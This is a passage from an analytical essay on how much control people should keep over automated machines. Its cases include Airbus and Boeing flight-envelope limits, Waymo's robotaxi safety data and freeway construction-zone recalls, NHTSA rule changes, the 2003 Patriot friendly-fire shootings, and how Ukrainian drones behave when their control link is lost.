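Machines do not always advance steadily from carrying a crew, to remote control, to full autonomy. The Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution in Massachusetts has used a crewed submersible called Alvin, a tethered robot called Jason, and robots that swim freely, and the newer vehicles did not make Alvin obsolete. Engineers also gave the free-swimming robots better acoustic links to the ship so that scientists could look at early results and change the plan during a dive.

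Early plans for the Apollo guidance computer called for a largely automatic flight, but the astronauts ended up working closely with it. Neil Armstrong took over from the automatic landing to avoid a field of boulders, though the computer still turned his commands into thruster firings.

The second myth is replacement, the idea that a machine takes over a person's job and leaves everything else the same. Mindell thinks automation usually changes the work and moves it elsewhere. A Predator drone has no pilot on board, but it needs a pilot and a sensor operator on the ground, and many other people to study its video.

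The third myth is that machines can be fully independent of people. NASA's Mars rovers can avoid some obstacles by themselves because radio signals take minutes to arrive, but scientists on Earth choose what the rovers investigate. Mindell finds that people design every supposedly autonomous machine, instruct it and use its results.

This last point is true, but people can design and launch a machine without taking part while it runs. The other two myths raise more practical questions, and Mindell's evidence on them comes mostly from expensive machines that each have many experts. A taxi fleet has many vehicles doing similar work, so its owner has much more to gain from removing people.

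Mindell doubted Google's plan for driverless cars. Waymo's robotaxis, which grew out of that plan, count against that doubt, but the remote worker in the school-bus case fits his claim that automation moves human work around.

### Airbus's limits and Boeing's

In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the pilot's controls send electrical signals to computers, which move the control surfaces. The software can therefore discourage the pilot from going past a set point or make it impossible to do so. Boeing engineer Bartley (2001), in *Boeing B-777*, calls the first approach "protection" and the second "limiting". Boeing chose protection for the 777, and Airbus uses limiting.

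Bank angle, how far an aircraft tilts sideways in a turn, is a good example. Airliners seldom bank more than about 30 degrees in ordinary flight. The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2014) for the Airbus A350 give the bank-angle figures that apply when that aircraft's flight controls are working normally.

| | Airbus A350 | Boeing 777 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pilot must keep applying force to hold the bank | Above 33 degrees | Above about 35 degrees |
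| Bank after the pilot lets go | Returns to about 33 degrees | Returns to about 30 degrees |
| Steepest bank the pilot can command | 67 degrees, or 45 degrees above maximum operating speed | No fixed stop; the pilot can overpower the resistance |

The figure of 67 degrees is based on the load the airframe is designed to carry, about 2.5 g. To turn without losing height, an aircraft needs lift equal to its weight divided by the cosine of the bank angle. That is twice its weight (2 g) at 60 degrees and about 2.5 g at 66 degrees. The FAA also limited how far Airbus's software could restrict the pilot. The software must allow a bank of 66 degrees with the wing flaps up, 60 degrees with them down, and at least 45 degrees when other protections come into play.

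The two designs are therefore similar up to 67 degrees of bank. Both let a pilot turn steeply but require continued effort. They differ only at steeper angles, which an airline pilot would hardly ever want to use. Much of the public dispute has been about a related limit in Airbus's software, which prevents the pilot from pulling more than 2.5 g.

The best argument for Boeing's approach is that designers cannot rule out an emergency that requires more than their limits allow. Evans reports the views of Ron Rogers, an A320 pilot who worked on aircraft design for the Air Line Pilots Association, a union. Airframes have a 50 per cent safety margin, so they should survive about 3.8 g. Rogers accepted that a pilot who pulled harder might damage the aircraft, but noted that "aircraft structural integrity is more severely compromised by terrain impact". The China Airlines crew pulled about 5 g as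 they came out of their dive. Parts of the tail tore off, but the aircraft landed safely in San Francisco.

The 777's pilots can also press a single guarded switch to get direct control. Airways, an aviation magazine, sums up Boeing's approach as "command, don't constrain" and says the 787 follows it too. Boeing has not always followed this approach, as the 737 MAX crashes showed.

John Lauber, then head of Airbus's safety office in Washington, argued that the limits should stop pilots from ever needing 5 g. He said that on an Airbus A340 in the same situation as the China Airlines 747, the automation would have stopped holding altitude as the speed fell and begun a descent to keep the aircraft flying.

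His better argument concerns a pilot who suddenly sees a mountain ahead. In an Airbus, the pilot can pull the stick fully back without worrying about stalling or breaking the aircraft. The software then finds the best angle for climbing, retracts the speed brakes and applies take-off thrust. A pilot without hard limits may hold back, since few pilots have felt anything close to 2.5 g, even in training. Lauber said the Airbus loses less height this way than it would under manual control, and in most crashes of this kind another 100 feet would have been enough to survive. A hard limit can therefore give an ordinary pilot more useful control over the aircraft.

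As a compromise, Rogers proposed a button that would allow an extra half g each time the pilot pressed it. Lauber replied that this could turn the beginning of a stall into a full stall, and that there were no data for teaching pilots when to press it. His reply is reasonable, but it also shows that rare emergencies are hard to prepare for because there will never be much data on them.

The accident figures support having some protection, but not one maker's version over the other's. Airbus (2023) reports that the latest generations of airliners with such protections have had 89 per cent fewer accidents from loss of control in flight. But it counts Boeing's 777 and 787 among the protected types, and newer airliners also have other improvements. CAST, a US aviation safety team, found that excessive bank played a role in 6 of 18 loss-of-control accidents and incidents, and recommended bank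 protection for new fly-by-wire airliners.

Neither kind of protection is always available. Airbus says its protections survive any single failure but may be lost after several, and the 777's switch off when enough of its systems or sensors fail. A crew may therefore have to fly without protection just when much else has gone wrong. Billings wondered whether pilots who felt protected would gradually pay less attention to safe limits.

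Hard limits probably help more in emergencies that designers have foreseen, and soft limits leave more options in those they have not. The case for keeping pilots began with unforeseen failures, which may favour Boeing's soft limits. But both companies can plausibly call their designs human-centred, so the principle that a design should serve the pilot does not determine who should have the last word. Billings warned that hard limits put designers, rather than pilots, in final command, though he did not think the question had a simple answer. Lauber and Rogers, whom he thanked for helping with his report, were on opposite sides of it eight years later.

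### Interrupting a machine without switching it off

Most interventions are routine. Some trucks have an assistant that brakes when a car gets too close. It can brake unnecessarily when cars join a motorway in front of the truck, so some drivers switch it off and then forget to switch it back on. *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) proposes a button that would pause the assistant for a set time and signal when it was working again.

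Intervenability is how easily a person can interrupt or redirect an automated process and then hand it back. An emergency stop button is different. Restarting the machine may be slow and costly, so people may avoid pressing the button and let a process they dislike continue. Herrmann also distinguishes intervention from reconfiguration, which changes the machine permanently. For example, someone who wants a weaker coffee should be able to get one without weakening everyone else's.

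An interface for intervening has to give people the information they need to decide whether to step in, including the likely effects. It must also make clear who is in control at each moment. Suppose a self-parking car is about to roll over the soil around a tree. The driver can correct it more sensibly if they know whether a camera is dirty or the software has misread the picture.

The interface must also let people act quickly and change only the part that needs correcting. They might intervene in what the machine senses, decides or does. Herrmann distinguishes six levels of intervention by how much planning they require.

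| Level | What the person does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Pauses the process | Stops a car from parking until a group of children has passed |
| 2 | Takes over in detail | Drives past a construction site |
| 3 | Changes a setting for now | Slows the car through beautiful scenery |
| 4 | Experiments with a setting | Raises an alarm's threshold to see whether the alarm was needed |
| 5 | Changes what happens over a future period | Reduces garden watering for several days |
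| 6 | Changes several linked processes | Delays household appliances until there is solar power |

Finally, the interface must let people end an intervention quickly, undo its effects where necessary, and see that the machine has resumed normal operation. It should also record each intervention, because frequent interventions of the same kind suggest that the machine needs reconfiguring.

These are sensible requirements, but Herrmann did not derive them from experiments, and he says nobody has yet built a complete interface of this kind. A good interface may also be useless in a bad workplace. For instance, an employee may not dare to reject a machine's maintenance order unless their managers support such decisions.

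Returning control to the system after a person intervenes again raises the question of who has the final say. A timer could expire while the driver still needs the system to leave the brakes alone. Herrmann suggests that a system might even end an intervention itself if the intervention could become dangerous. A designer who includes this feature sides with Airbus, at least for that machine, by giving the system the final say.

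### The value of skilled work

Skilled work can be good for the person doing it as well as for safety. People often enjoy using judgement and getting better at something difficult. A job spent watching a screen may pay the same and be equally safe, but many people would find it worse. According to Learmount, NASA researchers found that highly automated cockpits had inadvertently made the pilot "more of a monitor and less of a commander". This took away part of what had made the job worth doing, whether or not it made passengers safer.

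Designers can leave skilled work to the people who run the machines. In the 1980s the control engineer Howard Rosenbrock and his colleagues in Manchester worked on computer-controlled machine tools that skilled machinists would plan for and program themselves. In many factories a separate office did that work, and the machinist just loaded the metal. Herrmann hopes that intervening in automated systems will also help people learn on the job. An operator who has a spare pump ready, and so ignores a warning that the current one will fail, may learn something about both the pump and the software by seeing whether the pump fails.

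But new machines can also create skilled work. Some ocean scientists doubted that exploring through Jason's cameras was real exploration, but Mindell describes how its control room let a group of experts watch and discuss the seabed together, whereas Alvin had space for only three people. Some old skills, such as adjusting a carburettor by hand, are also not worth much effort to preserve.

The value of skilled work is a good reason to choose the more interesting of two designs when they are about equally safe and affordable, but not when the more interesting design is more dangerous, because passengers and bystanders would bear the risk for the worker's benefit.

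### Jobs and human error

A common objection is that human-centred design is really a way to protect jobs. Rogers worked with a pilots' union, which is a reason to check his claims but does not make them wrong, and Lauber's employment is a reason to check his too. Billings accepted that automation had replaced navigators and radio operators, and had later made it possible to fly complex airliners safely with two people instead of three. His principles are about how to treat the people who remain. Herrmann's approach can even reduce the need for people, since engineers should change a machine that repeatedly requires the same correction. The argument from skilled work is a case for protecting jobs, or at least their content, and its supporters should say so openly.

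The objection that people often perform badly when a machine needs them is harder to answer. Billings himself wrote that human error contributes to about two-thirds of airline accidents, and that even capable, motivated pilots get tired and lose concentration. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that automation can leave people with the hardest tasks while taking away the practice they need to do them.

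Supporters can reply that people perform badly because designers have kept them uninformed and out of practice. This is often plausible, but it could become an excuse for every human failure. A fair test would compare the machine alone with the same machine working alongside a well-informed, practised person. It would also have to count the failures that people correct before they cause accidents, which accident records mostly miss. If the machine still did better alone, the engineering case for keeping a person involved in that task would fail.

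Another reply is to have the automation monitor the person. The University of Illinois' *Designing Human-Centered Automation and Cockpit Displays to Enhance Pilot Situation Awareness* describes a prototype in which the pilot flies while the automation monitors the pilot and steps in when needed. This keeps the pilot in practice and leaves the monitoring to software, which cannot get bored. The designers still have to decide whether the pilot can overrule the automation.

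## The case for letting machines act alone where they do better

Some people think a machine should act alone if it does better that way than alongside a well-informed, practised person. They care most about how much harm a system prevents. People are the weaker part of some systems because they get tired, drunk or distracted and may take a second or more to react. A rule that keeps a person in charge of such a system leads to avoidable deaths. Supporters of this view therefore think regulators should set a performance standard and let either a person or a machine meet it.

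This argument supports letting a machine act alone only where measurements show that it does better than people. Even then, a good combination of person and machine might do better than the machine alone. Driving is probably the best test, because human drivers make many well-known mistakes, injuries are fairly easy to count, and robotaxis have now driven enough miles for a comparison.

Supporters also argue that delaying driverless cars can do harm. Waymo cites modelling by RAND, a US research organisation, which found that releasing the cars when they are slightly safer than people would prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. For example, if cars 10 per cent safer than people drove a tenth of all US miles, they would prevent about 1 per cent of the country's roughly 40,000 road deaths a year, or 400 deaths. But this argument depends on the early cars being safer, and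 a small advantage is harder to prove than a large one.

Driverless cars also help people who cannot drive. When Waymo opened its Houston service to everyone in August 2026, the National Federation of the Blind of Texas said it meant "better independence" for blind riders. Epilepsy Foundation Texas, a partner of the company, made a similar point about people with medical conditions that limit their driving. Waymo published both statements, so they are not a representative sample, but the benefit is obvious. If the law required someone in the car to be fit to take over, these passengers could not travel alone. They could ride with a paid safety driver, but the trip would probably cost about as much as an ordinary taxi.

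### Waymo's safety comparison

Waymo published its latest comparison with human drivers on 24 September 2026. It covers more than 270 million driverless miles, up to the end of June, in Atlanta, Austin, Los Angeles, Phoenix and San Francisco. The company estimates that its cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than people would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95 per cent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone.

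Waymo's safety pages have a more detailed breakdown, which covers 220.6 million miles up to March 2026. These are the main types of crash in which someone was hurt.

| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vehicles colliding at a junction | 340 | 13 |
| One vehicle hitting the back of another | 139 | 73 |
| Pedestrian | 81 | 6 |
| Single vehicle | 60 | 2 |
| Vehicles colliding side to side | 57 | 11 |
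| Cyclist | 56 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist | 38 | 6 |

Rear-end crashes fell the least and make up nearly half of Waymo's total. The company counts every crash regardless of fault, so the rear-end figure includes crashes in which another driver hit a Waymo from behind.

Waymo built the human benchmark from police crash records and official estimates of miles driven where its taxis operate. It counted only passenger vehicles and left out freeways. It gave more weight to the parts of each city where its taxis drive most, because crashes are more common in dense areas. Police never hear about an estimated 32 per cent of injury crashes, so Waymo raised the human injury rate to allow for them.

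Without that last adjustment, the human rate would be about 2.7 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.9. Waymo's rate was 0.7, so its cars would still have had about 73 per cent fewer such crashes per mile.

The differences between cities are more puzzling. Waymo's rate was 0.70 in San Francisco and 0.91 in Los Angeles, but the human benchmark was 7.25 in San Francisco and only 2.42 in Los Angeles. The estimated reduction was therefore 90 per cent in San Francisco and 62 per cent in Los Angeles, which is still large. San Francisco may be much harder for people to drive in but not for Waymo's cars, or the benchmark may be less exact than the headline figure makes it seem.

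The benchmark includes drunk drivers and old cars, so it is suitable for testing whether the taxis make the streets safer than they are now, but not whether they drive better than a sober professional. Waymo says no public figures allow a comparison with taxi drivers.

Some of the reduction also comes from cars travelling with nobody inside to be hurt. This cannot explain most of it, because crashes that set off an airbag in any vehicle fell by 82 per cent, and airbags inflate whether or not a Waymo has passengers.

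Waymo wrote this comparison about its own product, but scientific journals have reviewed its methods, and other researchers can recalculate the results from crash reports that Waymo must file by law. The nearest thing to an outside check is a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, though it is not fully independent because Waymo carried it out with Swiss Re, a company that insures insurers. Waymo's cars had 92 per cent fewer bodily injury claims than human-driven cars in general, and 90 per cent fewer than cars from the model years 2018 to 2021. The second figure is especially useful because many of those newer cars can brake automatically in an emergency, so it comes closer to comparing a machine alone with a person helped by one.

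Nobody can calculate the crash rates needed to make the same comparison for most of Waymo's competitors. According to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026), the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety complained that most companies do not report how many miles their driverless cars have covered.

### What 270 million miles can show

Deaths are much rarer than injuries, so comparing death rates takes many more miles of driving. In 2016 Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND calculated how far an autonomous fleet would have to drive to show that it was no deadlier than human drivers. They used the US rate for 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles.

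If a fleet is exactly as deadly as the average human driver, the chance of a death in any one mile, *p*, is 0.0000000109. The chance of driving *n* miles without a death is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, or very nearly e^(−*pn*). To be 95 per cent confident that a fleet is no worse than people, we need it to drive so far without a death that a fleet as deadly as the average human driver would have only a 5 per cent chance of doing the same.

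e^(−*pn*) = 0.05

*n* = −ln(0.05) / *p* = 2.996 / 0.0000000109 ≈ 275 million miles

A fleet has to drive about three times the average distance between events without having one. The required distance is much shorter for more common kinds of harm.

| Outcome | Human rate per million miles | Event-free miles needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crash with any injury | 3.91 | 0.8 million |
| Crash with serious injury or death | 0.23 | 13 million |
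| Death (US average, 2013) | 0.0109 | 275 million |

Waymo's cars have driven more than enough miles for the first two rows. By March 2026 they had been in about 3 crashes with a serious injury or death, compared with about 50 expected for human drivers over the same distance. If that benchmark is right, the difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the true reduction is probably above 80 per cent.

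The claim about deaths is not yet proven. Average drivers would have about 2.9 deaths in 270 million miles, so Waymo would be just short of RAND's threshold even if nobody had died. Someone did die in January 2025, when a speeding car in San Francisco hit a line of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo. The Waymo was not to blame, but the death still counts in the comparison because the national rate includes deaths regardless of fault. With one death, the distance needed rises to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not publish a separate comparison for deaths because it has not driven far enough.

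The national death rate is also a poor benchmark for city taxis. It includes freeways and country roads, and it counts each death once, however many vehicles were in the crash. If two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other, killing one person, the rate is one death per 200 miles, but each car has been in a fatal crash after only 100. Comparing Waymo's fatal crashes with the national death rate is therefore somewhat unfair to Waymo.

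Showing that a self-driving fleet is slightly safer than human drivers takes much longer than showing that it is no worse. If the fleet's true death rate were 20 per cent below the human rate, it would have to drive about 5 billion miles for an even chance of proving that it was safer. Over that distance there would be about 55 deaths with human drivers and 44 with the fleet, and a smaller gap could easily be luck. Regulators who wanted to release slightly safer cars early would therefore have to rely on injury data, simulations and tests.

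Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated what would have happened if its software had replaced one of the drivers. The software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started the collision, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. The second result is better evidence of skill, because a careful, sober person would probably also have avoided most of the crashes in the first driver's place. However, Waymo ran the simulation itself.

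Waymo's totals also combine many versions of its software. They show that the fleet has been safer so far, but they are weaker evidence about the safety of a new update.

### The construction zones

Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have had serious trouble. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo filed with NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, describes 13 cases from April and May 2026. In Phoenix, six cars drove past ramp-closure signs into planned construction zones. In the San Francisco Bay Area, seven more drove between cones into lanes where construction was under way, all on one day. The software had either failed to recognise the construction zone or given too much priority to avoiding other hazards.

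Waymo stopped driving on freeways and recalled 3,871 vehicles to update their software. Holt (2026) reported in July, in *Waymos are starting to run on freeways again*, that the company had resumed freeway driving on 25 June. The update made the cars better at recognising construction zones and made them slow down when they might be in one. The fix also included more human help, with extra remote assistance available for cars that still drove into a construction zone.

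The problem came back, and on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them an "imminent hazard to public safety". CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reported that three of them had entered a closed section of Route 101 and another had tried to pass police who were slowing traffic on Interstate 280. Waymo then stopped using freeways across the United States. The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* reported that Waymo filed another recall over closed freeway lanes on 19 November and was still working on the remedy. Waymo said nobody had reported a collision or injury in these cases.

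The injury figures could not have revealed this problem, because they exclude freeways and near misses injure nobody. A machine can do much better than people on average and still make mistakes that an ordinary driver would seldom make. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another recall, in May, of cars that might slow down for a flooded lane but not stop. Elliot Slade, whose Waymo drove through a construction zone that month, told CBS News that he saw signs and lights ahead and that the car sped up.

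Software errors can also affect many cars at once. Seven cars running the same program may well misread the same cones on the same day, which seven human drivers are unlikely to do. If workers had been in those lanes then, a good safety record could suddenly have become much worse.

Supporters of the performance argument can reasonably reply that hundreds of people die in US work-zone crashes every year, nearly always with a human at the wheel, and that nobody counts how often human drivers enter closed lanes without hitting anything. A strange mistake is also no worse for its victim than a familiar one. If cars prevented dozens of serious injuries in a city, removing them because of occasional odd mistakes would lead to more people being hurt. Software is also easier to correct than people. No driving school could retrain thousands of drivers in two weeks, but every Waymo capable of driving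 without a person had the update by 29 June.

But the November cases show that a quick update may not fix the problem. The recurrence is a good reason, even for someone who cares only about preventing harm, to test particular situations as well as overall crash rates. A regulator could require a car to recognise closed lanes, flooded roads and police directions, however low its overall crash rate is.

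Good performance in one operating domain is also weak evidence of good performance in another. Analysts see Waymo's data as limited because its cars use only urban roads that the company has already mapped (Quartz, 2026). None of the cities in the comparison gets much snow, but Waymo is preparing to launch in Denver, which does. Waymo's record is not evidence about Zoox's cars, which run different software.

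All of this is consistent with the performance argument, which applies only where machines do better. But a company cannot build a record in a new domain without driving there. One solution is to keep a trained driver in the car until there is enough evidence, as Waymo has said it will continue to do when testing on freeways. The company can remove this limit by showing good results.

### Rules for cars that nobody drives

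American vehicle standards set requirements for both performance and the driver's role. The federal brake standard, for example, limits stopping distance and requires a foot pedal, as the law firm Crowell & Moring explains. In June 2026 NHTSA proposed dropping the pedal requirement for vehicles without manual driving controls. The stopping-distance limits would stay the same, according to the trade publication The Brake Report.

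Jonathan Morrison, who runs NHTSA, said that "it doesn't make any sense to require manual controls" in a car designed never to have a human driver. He is plainly right about some equipment, since nobody needs a mirror or a windscreen wiper in a car that drives itself with other sensors. But people outside the car may sometimes need to move it. DeMattia, in *Feds Are Looking to Remove a Major Roadblock for Driverless Robotaxis*, notes that Morrison was also telling companies to keep their cars from blocking emergency crews, and suggests that a steering wheel would help. In Austin, a police officer used a driverless car's steering wheel to clear the way for an ambulance.

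Morrison answers that crews do not bring spare people to drive robotaxis away, so the cars should not be in the way to begin with. Such a performance requirement is better than requiring a steering wheel if the cars can meet it, but until they can, the wheel is a fairly cheap precaution.

On 31 July NHTSA gave Zoox, an Amazon company, permission to run a commercial service using cars with no steering wheel or pedals. NHTSA (2026) exempted the car from parts of eight standards until 31 July 2028, on the grounds that it was at least as safe overall as a car that met them all. Zoox may deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, according to Transport Topics' *Amazon's Zoox gets green light to deploy 5,000 robotaxis*. NHTSA will also issue "Operational Authorizations", which it can widen as the technology improves. The law firm Hunton notes that Zoox still needs permission from each state.

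Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, a campaign group, objected that Zoox had made promises without data to support them. The limit on numbers and the gradual authorisations reduce the harm a bad decision could do, but they do not replace evidence. A test of "at least equal" safety follows from the performance argument, but it is of little use if nobody can check whether it has been met.

In October, NHTSA proposed no longer requiring hand-operated indicators, hazard lights or headlight switches in driverless cars without manual controls, Land Line's *DOT clearing path for driverless vehicles* reported. By 3 December it had proposed changes to six standards, and Morrison said final rules would come soon, according to IT之家's *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地，特斯拉 Cybercab 合规路径将明确*. The existing standards still apply, and since September NHTSA has been investigating why Tesla certified its Cybercab,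 which has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors, without asking for an exemption. Tesla has continued to put the cars into service.

These changes remove requirements about the driver's role faster than they add requirements about how the car drives. The brake standard tests whether a car can stop within a set distance, but no federal standard yet tests whether the software brakes when it should. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that NHTSA intends to write one before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The agency is funding a three-year research consortium to gather the data, but if the work takes the full three years, it will finish several months after that date. This gap is a problem for anyone who wants performance rules to replace rules about the driver's role, because for now companies may be subject to neither.

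### Who bears the risk

Even if robotaxis reduce total injuries, they may change who gets hurt. People who are safer in a Waymo than driving themselves benefit, but road workers might be worse off. They are the most exposed to Waymo's construction-zone errors, though they may never ride in a robotaxi and have not agreed to the risk.

Waymo's figures are a partial answer to this objection. Injury crashes involving pedestrians and cyclists fell even more than injury crashes overall, so people outside the car clearly benefit too. But the figures do not count road workers, police officers directing traffic or children getting off a school bus separately, and groups this small could face a higher risk without visibly changing the average.

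Few people think a safety measure must help everyone to be acceptable. In the 1990s airbags saved many lives but killed some children and small adults, and regulators changed the airbags instead of banning them. They could similarly set a minimum safety standard for each group exposed to autonomous systems. This might slightly reduce the overall benefit, but that seems a fair trade for not putting road workers at risk to make everyone else safer.

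### Decisions people may want to keep

Some decisions may belong to people even if a machine would make them better. A patient can refuse an operation that software predicts would help, because it is the patient's body. A defendant might reasonably want a human judge even if a program gave more consistent sentences. The dignity argument against autonomous weapons is similar.

This objection has little force against robotaxis. Passengers still choose where to go, and hardly anyone thinks deciding when to brake is an important human right. Some people enjoy driving, which is a reason to let them drive their own cars, not to put a driver in every taxi.

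Supporters can also reply that people still make the important choices when they set the standard. Someone has to decide how to weigh a serious injury against a minor one, or how much traffic delay is acceptable for a small gain in safety. This works well for driving because most people roughly agree that a car should get them there without hurting anyone. It works less well for sentencing, where judges disagree about how much a sentence should punish, deter or reform. A program can therefore outperform them only by a measure that many of them would reject.

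## The case that remote or reduced control is unavoidable

Some people think remote or reduced human control is unavoidable when no person could decide in time. The crew of a ship under missile attack may have a few seconds, while a judge who distrusts a sentencing program can take another week to think. On this view, there is no point in asking whether a person or a machine would decide better on the ship.

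People who reach this conclusion often run together five claims.

- Events move too fast for a person to react.
- The machine is too far away for signals to arrive in time.
- The link between person and machine can fail, or an enemy can jam it.
- There are too many machines for the people available.
- Rivals will give their machines more independence, so anyone who holds back will lose.

These problems need different solutions. A better radio may fix a bad link, but it does not help someone who has two seconds to react, and hiring more staff does not shorten the signal delay to Mars.

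### A test for speed and distance

A person can control an action only if their decision takes effect before the harm does:

signal delay both ways + thinking time + machine's response time ≤ time before harm

Response time starts when the machine's sensors detect the danger. It includes the signal delay twice, because the information has to reach the person and the command has to travel back.

A radio signal takes roughly 3 to 22 minutes to travel between Earth and Mars, depending on where the planets are in their orbits. Even if operators on Earth responded instantly, their command would reach a rover 6 to 44 minutes after the event that prompted it. NASA's recent rovers have a top speed of about 4 centimetres per second, so a rover could travel between 14 and 106 metres in that time. It would hit a rock 5 metres ahead in about two minutes, too soon for a driver on Earth to stop it, so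 the rover's software has to prevent the collision.

But a rover can also stop, and little is likely to happen to it while it is parked. The time before harm is then hours or days, so people on Earth can easily pass the test. Scientists can therefore choose what the rover investigates.

A landing on Mars is harder because a spacecraft cannot pause during the descent, which takes about seven minutes. When the rover Perseverance landed in 2021, signals took about 11 minutes to reach Earth, so it was already on the ground when engineers learned that it had entered the atmosphere.

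On Earth, distance matters much less. A signal takes about a quarter of a second to travel up to a high-orbit communications satellite and back down, so sending a signal and getting a reply takes about half a second. That delay could matter to someone steering a car remotely, but not to someone deciding whether a drone should attack a fuel depot.

A ship's close-in missile defence has almost no signal delay because the crew is on board, but human approval can still take too long. Suppose a missile skims the sea at 300 metres per second, and the ship's last defence is a gun that can hit it from 2 kilometres away. The missile covers that distance in less than 7 seconds. If a sailor takes 5 seconds to check the screen and approve the shot, and the gun needs another 3 to aim and hit the missile, the missile reaches the ship first. Against a missile flying at twice the speed of sound, the gun's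 3 seconds would use up all the available time. The crew's only option is to switch the gun to automatic beforehand.

How much time people have before harm occurs also depends on their equipment. A radar that detected the slower missile 25 kilometres away would give the crew more than 80 seconds. They could then decide whether to defend the ship, even if they could not approve each burst of fire.

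Control at the moment of action requires more than passing the time test. The AutoPractices Project's *Strengthening Human Agency in the Military Domain* (2026), a guide that researchers in Denmark developed with 49 specialists, also counts understanding a system and being able to affect its use as parts of human agency.

### The Patriot shootings

In 2003 the US Army's Patriot air-defence system shot down two friendly aircraft, although people had the power to stop it. Patriot tracks objects by radar and fires missiles at them. *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017) describes its two modes: semi-automatic, in which it fires only if an operator authorises it, and automatic, in which it fires unless an operator stops it. Hawley, an army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, thinks intercepting a ballistic missile is too fast and complex for a person to approve each step. The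 army therefore used automatic mode against Iraqi Scud missiles in 1991.

On 22 March 2003, early in the invasion of Iraq, a Patriot battery in Kuwait tracked a British Tornado returning to base. The system classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and the Patriot crew's screen showed it coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired, killing both airmen, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004).

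A minute is much longer than a ship's gun allows, but the battery's crew had few ways to use it to identify the aircraft. Military aircraft carry a transponder that answers an electronic challenge to show that they are friendly. The Tornado's transponder had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. The battery could also have sent a simpler, unencrypted challenge, but nobody had loaded the codes for it. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had to contact headquarters through a neighbouring battery and had a poor picture of the surrounding airspace.

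The Ministry of Defence also notes that the army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

The machine's mistake therefore created the deadline. Waiting would have been harmless because there was no missile, but the crew had no good way to find that out. John McDermid argues, for the University of York, that overseers need knowledge from outside the machine. Here that applies to how much time they have as well as to the facts. If a machine supplies both the warning and the deadline, the power to veto its decision is of little use.

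After losing the Tornado, commanders wanted another check before Patriot fired again. They kept the batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that nothing could fire until someone made them ready. Radar interference then made a false ballistic missile appear on the screen, and the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready. According to Hawley, the officer only wanted to prepare, and either did not know or forgot that the batteries were in automatic mode. Because they were, his order was enough to make the first available launcher fire, and it destroyed a US Navy F-18.

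The officer could still have aborted the missile in flight. That power did not save the F-18, but it gave an army board a reason to blame him. The board thought he had enough evidence to abort and recommended a reprimand, which Hawley considers hindsight bias. In the Tornado case, US investigators found no negligence and nobody was disciplined, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (American Forces Press Service, 2004).

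Speed doesn't fully explain either shooting. Hawley traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, where objects are much easier to confuse. In its original guidance, the army told crews not to use automatic mode. Hawley thinks the Scud campaign made the army complacent. By his count, two of Patriot's 11 missile-defence engagements in 2003 hit friendly aircraft.

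The British inquiry also criticised Patriot's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, because they covered many types from around the world instead of the known threat from Iraq. Narrower criteria, the missing codes or working communications would each have made the Tornado's loss less likely, without anyone having to react faster.

### When the link fails

The argument from unreliable links is strongest in war, because an enemy will try to cut the link when it matters most. Dmytro Zhluktenko, an analyst with a Ukrainian drone regiment, says operators often lose the signal before their drone reaches its target. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have a "target lock", as described in UNIAN's *Украинские БПЛА научились поражать цель, даже когда РФ глушит связь с оператором*. The operator chooses a target and marks it for the drone's camera. If the link then fails, the software keeps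 steering towards that target.

Links also fail without jamming. Ukraine's Hornet drone uses the satellite internet service Starlink, and a steep dive can make its antenna lose the satellite. In October 2026 a disruption to Starshield, the military version, caused Ukrainian troops to lose more than $1 million worth of drones and stopped almost all of one commander's operations for three days, according to NDTV's *Ukraine's Drones Drop Like Flies From Sky After Starshield Disruption*.

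A working link can also be dangerous, because the enemy can exploit it. A Ukrainian officer said in The Kyiv Independent's *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* that his unit poses as the operators of Russian drones and sends the drones false commands. For a time, one such command made drones disconnect from their controllers and fall to the ground.

Designers have to decide what a drone does when it loses its link, and each option has a drawback.

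| What the drone does | Example | Drawback |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls | Many Ukrainian drones during the Starshield disruption | The army loses the drone, which may land on someone |
| Turns back to where it last had a signal | Some Russian drones | The enemy can switch jamming on and off until the drone runs out of fuel |
| Continues to a target that a person chose | Ukrainian drones with target lock | Nobody can call off the strike |
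| Follows a planned route and attacks when it detects a target | Some drones in Ukraine's June 2025 raid on Russian airbases | Something else on the route may resemble a target |

A robotaxi that loses its communications link can usually stop somewhere safe. For a military drone, giving up the attack may also be the safest option for civilians, but the enemy can exploit this. A safe fallback is therefore possible in war, but it means giving up some attacks that would have succeeded.

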